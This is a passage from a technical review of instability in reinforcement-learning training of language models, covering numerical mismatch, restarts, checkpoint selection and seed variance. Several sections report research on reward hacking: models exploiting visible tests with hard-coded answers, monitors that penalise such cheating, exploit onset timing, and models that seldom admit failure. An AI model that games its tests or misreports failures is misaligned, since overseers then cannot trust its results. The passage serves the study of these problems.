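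The schedule keeps the learning rate constant until 1.8 times the step of the surge, then halves it at equal intervals down to a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷ at step 204 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at step 408, and reaches the minimum of 10⁻⁷ at step 816. The schedule kept the mismatch low and raised peak accuracy for both this model and an 8-billion-parameter one. The factor of 1.8 comes from experiments with the same model family, so it may not suit others.

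The two accounts are compatible. VeXact prevented collapse without changing the learning rate, and Zhang and colleagues prevented it without removing the mismatch. Plausibly, the mismatch introduces errors and the learning rate determines how quickly they accumulate. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) adds some support for the role of noise. Its method reduces gradient variance, which in its experiments also kept the mismatch and response length steady.

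But a lower learning rate may only postpone a collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues trained two Llama models on rollouts from slightly outdated weights. In every run that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which means 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷. If the same rule applied to the run that collapsed at step 300, a tenfold lower rate would delay the collapse to step 3,000. Some settings do seem to be stable, though. At rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or less, the larger Llama model ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as the rule would predict.

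### Rounding error and outdated weights

Many large systems keep sampling while the training software updates the weights, so rollouts often come from an older version of the policy. Li, Zhou and Lan split the total mismatch into the part due to old weights and the part due to different arithmetic:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

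Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities the training software computes with the current weights and with the sampler's weights, and q is the probability the sampler computes. In the runs with the 8-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token. The policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude when the sampler kept its initial weights. This lag compounds because a biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

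Li, Zhou and Lan found a steady numerical discrepancy, while Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Li, Zhou and Lan stopped after 40 steps, but the other runs lasted hundreds, and rounding error may begin to matter more only late in training.

Subtracting the drift corrected for the 8-bit sampler, but with outdated model weights the same model reached only 12.2% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for up-to-date sampling. Combining drift subtraction with importance weights reached 32.0%. On Qwen3-1.7B, importance weights alone began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore treat the two sources of mismatch separately and copy the current model weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 51.9%, compared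 with 57.6% for up-to-date sampling.

### Higher-precision numbers

Some of the mismatch comes from the number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses eight of them for range and seven for precision, while FP16 uses five for range and ten for precision. The next representable number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Near 20, a plausible value for a logit, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a token's odds by up to 6%, compared with 0.8% in FP16.

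Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that switching both the training and sampling software to FP16 made training more stable and faster across several algorithms and model families. FP16 also reduces a problem that importance weights leave in place. With those weights, training optimizes the policy as the training software computes it, but users normally get the sampling software's version.

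However, FP16 has a narrower range. It can't represent numbers above about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero. Developers therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by the same factor afterward. All the processors must use the same factor at each step.

Later results are less favorable to FP16. Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't prevent collapse in their setup. In the comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, FP16 improved the average score by less than 0.3 points over no correction on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

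### Truncated and masked weights

The exact weight p/q removes the bias for each token but can make the gradient extremely noisy. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the upper limit on the gradient's squared error was more than 20 times higher with the weights than without them. Tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the weights' variance.

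Truncation lowers any weight above a cap to the cap, while masking drops tokens whose weights exceed it. With a cap of 2, a token with a weight of 5 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and is ignored under masking. Both methods bring back some bias. The usual implementations also need an extra forward pass to recompute the old probabilities. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the extra pass takes about a quarter of the training computation.

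Results with truncation vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, capping individual tokens' weights prevented collapse, while most of the other weighting methods failed more completely than using no correction. In Qi, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, truncated runs collapsed sooner. Their own method, DPPO, limits how far the policy changes, and a previously stable version collapsed when they measured that change from recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's own.

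Yu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed cap mainly limits the weights of unlikely tokens, which vary most. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The maximum weight is therefore 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.023 for one with a probability of 99%. They trained each model on school mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over three seeds.

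| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GSPO | 28.9 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

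CIS had the highest average each time, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with three seeds. A badly chosen threshold made a much larger difference. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as CIS but left the model with an average score of 8.9.

### Replayed expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to mismatch. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, which changes the rest of the computation.

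*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the sampling and training software on Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The paper's remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts the sampling software used and makes the training software use the same ones. The training software still computes how much each expert contributes, so the router can keep learning.

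Replay halved the KL divergence between the two programs, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a comparable model without experts. It slowed training by 3.45% and needed memory to store the recorded choices. In one setting, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120, and Ma and colleagues report that replay prevents such collapses. But replay isn't always necessary, since Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that DPPO without it outperformed their baseline methods that used it.

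Replay leaves other rounding differences in place. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order of addition the same even when the training and inference programs split the model across different numbers of GPUs.

### What a spike can diagnose

Researchers use the word "spike" for sudden jumps in several quantities, which can have different causes.

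| Signal | What a jump can indicate | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Extreme weights in a batch | Whether the policy is getting worse |
| Gradient norm | A large update or growing noise | The source of the noise |
| KL divergence | A gap between two particular distributions | What happens in contexts outside the sample |
| Response length | More room for errors to compound | Whether the longer answers are better |

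The loss is the least informative metric about performance. Right after sampling, with recomputation and no KL penalty, every ratio is 1 and GRPO's loss is minus the average advantage, which is zero whether the policy solves 10% of the problems or 90%. In the REINFORCE runs by Zhong and colleagues, the loss and the gradient norm behaved abnormally as reward fell, but in the GRPO run with bypass, reward fell without a comparable jump in the loss.

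The gradient norm can also spike too late to serve as a warning. In the run with recomputation, it spiked only after reward had begun to fall. A single spike may come from a rare token under the KL penalty rather than from mismatch.

The meaning of a KL spike depends on which two distributions the developer compared. They may be the policy and its reference model, the two programs at the same weights, or the policy before and after an update. In the run with recomputation, the KL between the policy before and after an update stayed almost flat for 700 steps on both of two common estimators, while reward was already falling.

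The text used to measure KL divergence also matters. In two of the collapses that Li, Zhou and Lan recorded, the KL divergence from up-to-date training looked normal because they had measured it on text from the old sampler. The problem was visible in the policy's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens that the starting model gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

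Response length was the earliest warning sign in Zhang and colleagues' runs, but answers also get longer when a model learns to reason at greater length. After a collapse, answers can become shorter or longer. In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments, some failed runs produced answers of about 26 tokens, and another kept writing until it reached the length limit. Song and colleagues tested the similarity between successive gradients as another signal, but near the edge of stability it rose only around the time of the collapse.

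None of these signals rules out Huang and colleagues' rival explanation that accuracy falls late in training because the policy has lost too many strategies. Repeating the run with a zero-mismatch sampler would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy still collapsed, numerical mismatch could not be the cause.

### Whether instability separates near-identical runs

When settings are near the boundary between stable and unstable training, one unlucky batch could decide whether a run fails. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of triggering a feedback loop that ends in collapse. After 1,000 steps, 63% of runs would have failed and 37% would have survived by luck. If a rounding difference changed a token in a critical rollout, it could cause one run to fail while another survived. With settings far from the boundary, either all runs would fail or all would survive.

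The three runs that Song and colleagues compared, each with a different seed, fit the second case, since they broke down at the same batch of rollouts even at the learning rate closest to the edge. But each batch was used for 32 updates, so the runs could have broken down up to about 30 updates apart.

Other repeated runs did reach opposite outcomes. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-1.7B three times with each method. With their correction but without refreshing the sampler, two of the three runs fell below the starting model's accuracy within 40 steps. With importance weights and a refreshed sampler, one of three collapsed. Yu, Zhao and colleagues' runs with the fixed cap of 1.13 also varied widely. Their scores on the school mathematics test averaged 15% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so at least one run must have scored above 33%.

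These experiments show that runs of an unstable recipe can end very differently, but they don't separate the effect of rounding from that of random sampling. A cleaner test would fix every random draw and change only the arithmetic. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes close to this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two runs with the same seed, code and settings were 1.12 apart on the paper's measure, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds, so most of the distance appeared even with the seed fixed. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for reinforcement learning, or to have checked whether the runs that survive an unstable period use different strategies afterward.

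## Restarts and changes of behavior between checkpoints

When a run crashes or collapses, developers often resume from a saved checkpoint, sometimes with a fix or a new setting, instead of restarting from the original model. They also choose which checkpoint of a finished run to evaluate or release. Either choice can change the behavior that people later attribute to the training recipe.

### What a restart restores

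A full checkpoint holds more than the weights.

| Part of the run | If the restart restores it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The policy has the same probabilities as before | Training begins again from another model |
| Optimizer state | Updates keep their usual direction and size | The first updates can be unusually large |
| Learning-rate schedule | The rate continues from its last value | The rate may jump back to its starting value |
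| Position in the prompts | The run continues with the next unused prompt | The run repeats some prompts and may miss others |
| Random state | The same random draws follow | New draws produce different rollouts |
| Settings and code | The recipe stays the same | The run continues under a different recipe |

The optimizer state matters because it holds the running averages that AdamW uses to smooth and scale each step. When the gradient is mostly noise, averaging with the common decay setting of 0.9 cancels much of the noise, and a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If a restart clears the averages, the first gradient has no earlier gradients to be averaged with, so the first step is the full learning rate, more than four times as large. The effect fades over the next ten or twenty steps, and gradually warming up the learning rate can prevent these larger steps.

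Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, built a system of AI agents that supervises a reinforcement-learning run and intervenes while it is under way. They describe a run by its weights θ, its runtime state z (the optimizer, trainer, rollouts and position in the data) and its configuration c. Some interventions change c while the run continues and leave θ and z alone. Others, such as editing the training code, require a restart from a checkpoint b:

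$$(\theta,\,z,\,c)\ \to\ (\theta_b,\,z_b,\,c\oplus\delta)$$

When a training run restarts from an earlier checkpoint with a change to its configuration, code or data, a difference in behavior may come from that change, from the return to older weights, or from new random draws.

Training agents adds another kind of state, because a rollout may consist of many commands in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files. *Belayer* (2026) decides after each command whether to save the container by comparing the expected time to regenerate lost work with the delay that saving would cause. If the software has to regenerate part of a rollout, the model may choose different commands the second time.

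### Why each restart starts a new branch

If a run saves a checkpoint at step 400 and crashes at step 450, the resumed run has to repeat the last 50 steps. It will repeat them exactly only if the software restores everything in the table and the arithmetic is identical. Otherwise it draws different rollouts and learns from them, so it shares only the first 400 steps with the original run.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how far such branches can separate. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. They also measured failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admits that it failed.

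Researchers saved the weights, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, trainer and random state at step 150, then launched ten continuations with the same prompts in the same order, changing only the randomness of later rollouts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, failure disclosure at step 300 ranged from 11% to 88%, while the share of puzzles solved varied much less. Most branches stayed closer together, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the eight tests.

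Restoring the random state may not be enough to reproduce a run if it resumes on different hardware. Training software splits each batch into smaller pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients. A different split changes the rounding but not the exact sum. Feng and colleagues trained with six configurations that split the batch differently, all with the same seed. Failure disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%, while the solve rate stayed between 33% and 46%. Repeating a run in the same configuration gave a bit-for-bit identical result in all five trials. Rounding alone was therefore enough to make the reinforcement learning runs differ, at least for a small model. Moving from one type of GPU to another could change the generated text from the first training step.

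A KL penalty can keep branches closer together. Feng and colleagues trained with a penalty (β = 0.04) on failed but correctly formatted responses, then restarted from ten checkpoints with the penalty either on or off. Keeping it on cut the standard deviation of disclosure among branches of the same checkpoint by about half and lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. When they introduced the penalty only at the restart, they could not establish that it reduced the spread among branches. The effect of a setting can therefore depend on whether the run had it before the restart.

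### What reports disclose about restarts

Tang and colleagues report a 14.7-day run on coding tasks that resumed after 11 runtime failures. The model's pass@1 on software-engineering tasks rose from 52.3% to 65.1%. Their system records the run's lineage, including abandoned attempts. The gain was measured over the whole sequence of segments and repairs, so it doesn't show what an uninterrupted run would have reached.

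Developers also plan some restarts, as in ProRL. A Microsoft report on GitHub Copilot's code-editing model describes a second phase of reinforcement learning that continued from the model trained in the first.

Restarts can also affect which runs end up in a comparison. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added periodic tests on held-out problems after some runs had started. Three early runs that lost their machines gained these tests after restarting, while other early runs never had them. To check whether the runs with test results were unusual, the researchers compared the share of passing solutions during training that involved cheating. Under their main penalty, this share was 2.9% in runs with the tests and 2.2% in runs without them, which gives little sign of a biased selection.

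### Choosing among branches

A developer who launches several branches and keeps the one with the highest reward selects for anything that raises reward. Suppose each branch independently has a 10% chance of discovering an exploit, and the exploit always earns more than honest solutions. The developer then has a 41% chance of ending up with the exploit when keeping the best of five branches, and a 65% chance with the best of ten. The chance rises because the developer keeps the exploit if any branch finds it, even though each branch is no more likely to do so.

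Returning to an earlier checkpoint applies the same kind of selection over time. *Ctrl-Z* (2019), which predates this kind of training for language models, automated the practice by repeatedly testing whether a policy was still improving and reverting to the best earlier version when it was not. This can help a run recover from a collapse, but if the score rewards an exploit, it also rejects branches that have lost the exploit.

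Selecting a model by a held-out test instead of the training reward helps only with behavior that the test measures. In the widest test by Feng and colleagues, the ten branches differed much less in solve rate than in disclosure rate. A developer who picked a branch by its solve rate could easily have ended up with a model that rarely admits failure.

A checkpoint with a good score can also be a poor place to resume. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model, saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through its fine-tuning data. The runs from the first and last checkpoints collapsed. The last checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the middle one before reinforcement learning, but its training-inference mismatch was about five times as large.

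Low entropy can carry over in the same way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model to be confident in its answers, without checking whether they were correct, and then switched to GRPO for 40 steps. From the step-50 checkpoint, the model reached 15.1% on a programming test, about the same as the 15.4% from ordinary GRPO. Later checkpoints had already lost most of their entropy, and 40 steps of GRPO did not restore their performance. More steps might have, but a model restarted from such a checkpoint produces few different answers to learn from.

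### Ten pairs of runs continued from step 120

Jiang and colleagues recorded individual runs over a long continuation, which is rare. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus ten times a monitor's score for shortcuts such as hard-coded answers. The main monitor, HackTrace, uses the model's internal activity as it writes code. A comparison monitor uses its internal activity when it is asked whether it responded truthfully.

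The researchers first trained the model for 120 steps, with eight rollouts of one problem per step. They then continued ten pairs of runs to step 360, keeping the optimizer state and the learning rate. The two runs in each pair shared a seed but differed in the monitor. At each checkpoint, the model made one attempt at each of 60 held-out problems. In some runs, it stopped writing solutions entirely. The table shows the share of attempts without a solution.

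| Run | Step 120 | Step 240 | Step 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace penalty, seed 11 | 100% | 17% | 27% |
| HackTrace penalty, seed 3 | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| HackTrace penalty, average of ten | 26% | 17% | 21% |
| Comparison penalty, seed 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparison penalty, seed 15 | 75% | 13% | 100% |
| Comparison penalty, average of ten | 41% | 74% | 90% |

Seed 11 under the HackTrace penalty looked like a complete failure at step 120 but passed the tests on 20% of problems by step 360, close to the average of 22% for that penalty. Seed 3 never recovered. Under the comparison penalty, five runs in addition to seed 4 were writing no solutions at step 360. Empty answers lasted to the end of these runs, but they may not be permanent, since seed 11 recovered.

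With the comparison monitor, the model could earn more reward by giving an empty answer than by solving the problem honestly. Late in the first 120 steps, this monitor penalized honest passing solutions by an average of 1.99, about twice the reward for passing, while HackTrace penalized them by 0.05. Jiang and colleagues consider the empty answers consistent with this excessive penalty. A version of the comparison monitor trained on more complete labels avoided the decline, so the problem was not inherent to that kind of monitor.

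It is less clear why seed 11 recovered. It may never have stopped writing solutions entirely. If the true share of attempts with a solution were 1%, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none in 60 attempts. At that rate, the policy would still write about ten solutions over 120 further steps for training to reinforce. The KL penalty (β = 0.1) also pulled the policy back toward the original model, which does write code. Nobody has tested either explanation.

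### How much 60 attempts can establish

For a behavior with true frequency p, the standard error of its measured frequency in n independent attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 60 attempts, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points at a frequency of 20% and 6.5 points at 50%. Both measurements contribute error when we compare two checkpoints, so a difference must exceed about 14 points at frequencies near 20%, or 18 points near 50%, to fall outside the usual 95% range for chance.

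In seed 11, the number of empty answers fell from 60 of 60 (100%) to 10 (17%), far more than chance can explain. The later rise to 16 (27%) is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be noise. Both checkpoints were tested on the same 60 problems, so comparing them problem by problem might be somewhat more precise.

A result of 0% or 100% also does not rule out rare behavior. If none of 60 attempts contains a solution, the true frequency could still be as high as about 5%. At that frequency, a group of eight rollouts would include at least one solution 34% of the time.

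Checking many runs for changes raises the chance of a false alarm. Comparing steps 120 to 240 and 240 to 360 in each of 20 runs gives 40 comparisons, and chance alone would put about two of them outside the 95% range. Averages over ten runs are more reliable because they also reflect how much the seeds differ. At step 120, honest passes were 5.8 points higher in the HackTrace runs than in the comparison runs (95% interval −4.7 to +16.3). By step 240, the difference was 19.5 points (12.0 to 26.7), so a study that stopped at step 120 would have missed a large difference between the two penalties.

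Larger tests can detect smaller changes. The main Countdown test by Feng and colleagues uses 480 answers per checkpoint, and a little over half are failures. At a disclosure rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain a range from 11% to 88%. But a precise measurement of one checkpoint doesn't show how the behavior will change over the next hundred steps.

### Checkpoints in GitHub's code-editing model

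*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how developers chose among checkpoints of a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. They screened the checkpoints with 19 test cases, based mostly on failures seen in internal testing, and another language model marked each response pass or fail. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, then tested at shorter intervals around the promising ones, for example every 10 steps.

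In the two runs that produced released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. Microsoft released the checkpoints from step 690 of the first run and step 590 of the second, which had the highest scores in their runs. Other experimental runs had lower average scores, and their scores varied more.

Some of this variation could come from the test having only 19 cases. Suppose a model passes each case with probability 17/19 and no longer changes during training. It would score 19 about 12% of the time and 14 or less about 4% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, it would have a 92% chance of at least one perfect score and a 58% chance of at least one score of 14 or less. This calculation treats the cases as equally difficult and independent, which they probably aren't. Each run also had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that scored at least 18,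 which suggests a real difference if the stretch was long.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a checkpoint's quality. Microsoft reduced this risk by using the 19 cases only as a first screen. Promising checkpoints then went through four larger benchmarks, internal testing and randomized experiments with users. Microsoft also selected across runs. The first released model followed 173 reinforcement-learning runs, and the second followed another 35. These counts show how much selection can precede a single release, but they don't measure how much one recipe varies by chance, because developers changed data and rewards along the way.

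### How a selection rule can create or hide a difference

Two equally good runs can appear different if a developer tests more checkpoints of one and reports only each run's best score. Suppose both runs have a true success rate of 20% at every checkpoint, and each test uses 60 attempts. If the developer tests six checkpoints of the first run and 60 of the second, the expected best scores are about 27% and 32%.

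Reporting a run's best checkpoint can also make a brief success look like the run's final result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 models on random rewards and tested them on school mathematics. In one set of 96 runs, 35 reached at least 50% accuracy at some scheduled test, but only 15 finished with at least 50%. The success rate would therefore be 36% based on best checkpoints but 16% based on final ones.

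The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose data for five rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The agents saw scores on one set of tests, and the researchers measured the results on another. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the best visible score came before the last round. With Qwen3-4B-Base, Codex's final model scored 42.1% on medical questions and Claude Code's scored 40.8%. At the checkpoints with the best visible scores, Claude Code's model led by 43.7% to 42.1%. These runs did not use reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises in any training whose scores rise and fall.

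Checkpoint selection can also hide differences in how runs changed during training. Under the HackTrace penalty, seeds 4 and 11 had pass rates of 40% and 0% at step 120. By step 360, the rates were 18% and 20%, a difference of one problem. The two runs would look similar if only their final checkpoints were compared, although seed 4 had declined and seed 11 had recovered from 0%.

When a run fails, there may be no meaningful checkpoint to choose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad advice or writing insecure code, and tested whether it also became malicious on unrelated questions. The run that rewarded incorrect health advice collapsed. It never earned high reward or gave malicious answers on the main test, so the researchers picked a checkpoint arbitrarily.

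For the other runs that rewarded bad answers, they chose the last checkpoint that stayed below a limit on incoherent responses. For runs that rewarded good answers, they chose a checkpoint soon after the reward stopped rising. These rules are reasonable, because incoherent text is hard to classify and the good runs never became malicious. But the chosen models had different amounts of training, and the misalignment score of the bad-advice runs rose as training continued. A stricter limit on incoherence could have led to an earlier checkpoint and made those runs look less malicious.

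The arbitrary choice probably had no effect on the collapsed run's misalignment score, which was zero throughout. But o3-mini never learned to give bad health advice reliably in that run, so the score isn't evidence that it can learn to do so without becoming malicious more broadly. A reader who didn't know about the collapse might draw that conclusion.

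## What repeated runs of the same recipe show

Few studies repeat one recipe often enough to show the range of its outcomes. Jiang and colleagues did so in a small coding experiment, separate from the runs they continued to step 360. They trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times on programming problems, using a different seed each time. The prompt for each problem included one test, and the other tests were hidden. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 points per 100 characters of code. Each run lasted 120 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. Each trained model then attempted 60 held-out problems.

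The researchers also trained ten runs with a penalty equal to ten times a monitor's score. The monitor works like the one in their longer runs that asks the model whether it responded truthfully. They sorted all 20 runs by two pass rates at step 120.

| End state | Definition | Runs without monitor penalty | Runs with monitor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the test | Pass rate on the visible test is more than 30 points above the pass rate on all tests | 7 | 2 |
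| Collapsed | Passes the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | All other runs | 1 | 7 |

Jiang and colleagues call the runs in the last row "alive and honest", but they base the label only on pass rates. The one run in that row without the monitor penalty passed the visible test on five of the 60 problems and solved none completely, so it was close to collapse. The seven exploiting runs were much alike, passing the visible test on 54 to 60 problems and all the tests on just one.

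With the monitor penalty, the seven runs that did neither solved between 14 and 27 problems completely. All ten runs averaged 28.5%, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. One of the two exploiting runs was borderline, because it solved 21 problems and passed only the visible test on 20 more, where the limit was 18.

Ten seeds are enough to show that the monitor penalty probably helped. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the penalty had no effect. The result is p ≈ 0.02 for the number of runs that neither collapsed nor exploited the test, and p ≈ 0.07 for the number that exploited it. The individual rates are still uncertain, since seven exploiting runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. If a recipe collapses 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

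With a much weaker KL penalty and no monitor penalty, training collapsed and the model solved nothing. Its two pass rates were equal, so a rule based only on the gap between them would have labeled the model honest. This is why Jiang and colleagues added the separate category for collapse.

Policy entropy was not reported for this experiment, so nobody can say whether the collapsed runs had lost their variety first. The reward deduction for code length is another possible cause, though nobody has tested this explanation. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail, two of them with 200 characters and six with 400. Their rewards are −0.006 and −0.012. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short programs get an advantage of +1.73 and the long ones −0.58, the same as if the two short programs had passed and the others had failed. A run that goes through a period of frequent failures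 could therefore learn to write shorter and shorter programs.

### Where a recipe leaves the outcome to chance

The strength of the monitor penalty affects how much runs differ. In their larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues included problems whose visible tests contained a wrong answer, so an honest solution could not pass. They trained 16 pairs of runs for 120 steps at each penalty strength, again with one seed and two monitors per pair.

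When the penalty was ten times the monitor's score, the share of passing solutions that cheated averaged 2.7% with one monitor and 4.4% with the other. The 95% interval for the difference was −6.8 to +1.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9 points for the difference within a pair. When the penalty equaled the monitor's score, the averages were 29.8% and 38.8%, and the interval was −36.3 to +17.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 55 points. If the runs were independent and either all or none of each run's passing solutions cheated, the standard deviation would be 67 points, so most of these runs must have ended up near one extreme or the other.

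A possible reason is that the weaker penalty left only a small gap between the rewards for cheating and failing. Under the HackTrace monitor, a program that cheated and passed earned about 0.11 on average, and a program that failed earned about −0.05, so a small error in the monitor's score could reverse their order. With a penalty of ten times the score, a detected cheat would earn about −7.9, and a small error would be unlikely to raise that above the reward for failing.

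The same experiment is a weak test of whether a stronger KL penalty makes runs more alike. The difference between the two monitors had a standard deviation of about 10 points across 11 pairs with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1), compared with 3 or 4 points across eight pairs with the weaker one (β = 0.0001). In theory, the stronger penalty should have made the spread smaller, but the monitor penalty had nearly eliminated cheating at both settings, so the KL penalty had few differences left to reduce.

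### How much the timing varies

Runs that reach the same end state can get there at very different times. Deng and colleagues studied this timing in 325 runs of Qwen3 models, with 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. They defined onset as the step at which exploits reach half of all rollouts. For the main comparison, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with eight recipes and ten seeds per recipe.

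To test how well a few real runs predict further ones, each recipe's ten runs were split at random into two groups of five, and the median onset of one group was used to predict the median of the other. Over 100 such splits, the average error was 23.5%. If onsets follow a bell curve, this error implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 39% of the median. With a median onset at step 100, about a third of runs would have their onset before step 61 or after step 139.

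Each recipe fixed the prompt order, so it was the same for all ten seeds. In most training setups, the seed also determines the prompt order, which would add to the variation.

The researchers then compared the real runs with their simulator, SimHack. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of rollouts B from these probabilities S and updates them roughly as follows:

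$$S_{t+1}\ \propto\ a(B_t)\,S_t+b(B_t)$$

The factor a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies on a prompt, and b adds new ones, including some that spread from other prompts. The researchers fitted both to ten runs of a smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with a single recipe, then simulated each of the eight target recipes 100 times. The simulated medians differed from the real ones by 11.3% on average. The simulator also ranked the recipes better than five real runs did, with a rank correlation between predicted and real onsets of 0.85, compared with 0.67.

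Both errors are partly due to the test runs themselves, because the median of only five runs is noisy. Even a perfect forecast of each recipe's true median would have missed the test groups by roughly 17%, so chance in the test runs could account for all of the simulator's remaining error. The simulator had less of an advantage in predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop before an unlucky run goes wrong. Its error score for the 20th percentile was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes.

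SimHack doesn't model rounding errors or token entropy. Its only source of randomness is which rollouts it draws. It still predicts the distribution of onsets about as well as five real runs do, or better, so random sampling followed by feedback may be enough to explain most of the spread. Other causes could still contribute, because the fitted factors could absorb some of their effects. Deng and colleagues recorded rollouts, behavior labels and rewards at every step but do not report policy entropy, so their data can't settle the question directly.

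### Prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts

Changing the recipe can move the onset by more than chance does. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, then trained real models with them. The onset in these models came 96.6% later on average than in models trained with four ordinary orders, a difference of more than two standard deviations of a single run. Before the onset, these models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly.

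One of the ordinary orders put easy problems first, as is common in this kind of training, and led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when the policy rarely solves them legitimately and an exploit competes with few legitimate solutions.

Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could also make the onset earlier. If a policy uses an exploit in 0.1% of its rollouts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Larger groups did not make the timing clearly more regular. The error of five real runs was 40% with 32 rollouts and 22% with 64, compared with 17% and 28% for two random prompt orders with 16 rollouts.

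The recipe with a lower learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, had a prediction error of exactly zero. Runs that never reach the onset count as lasting until the end of training, so probably few or none of these ten runs reached it. They would then agree because training ended first, and results might have differed between seeds if it had continued.

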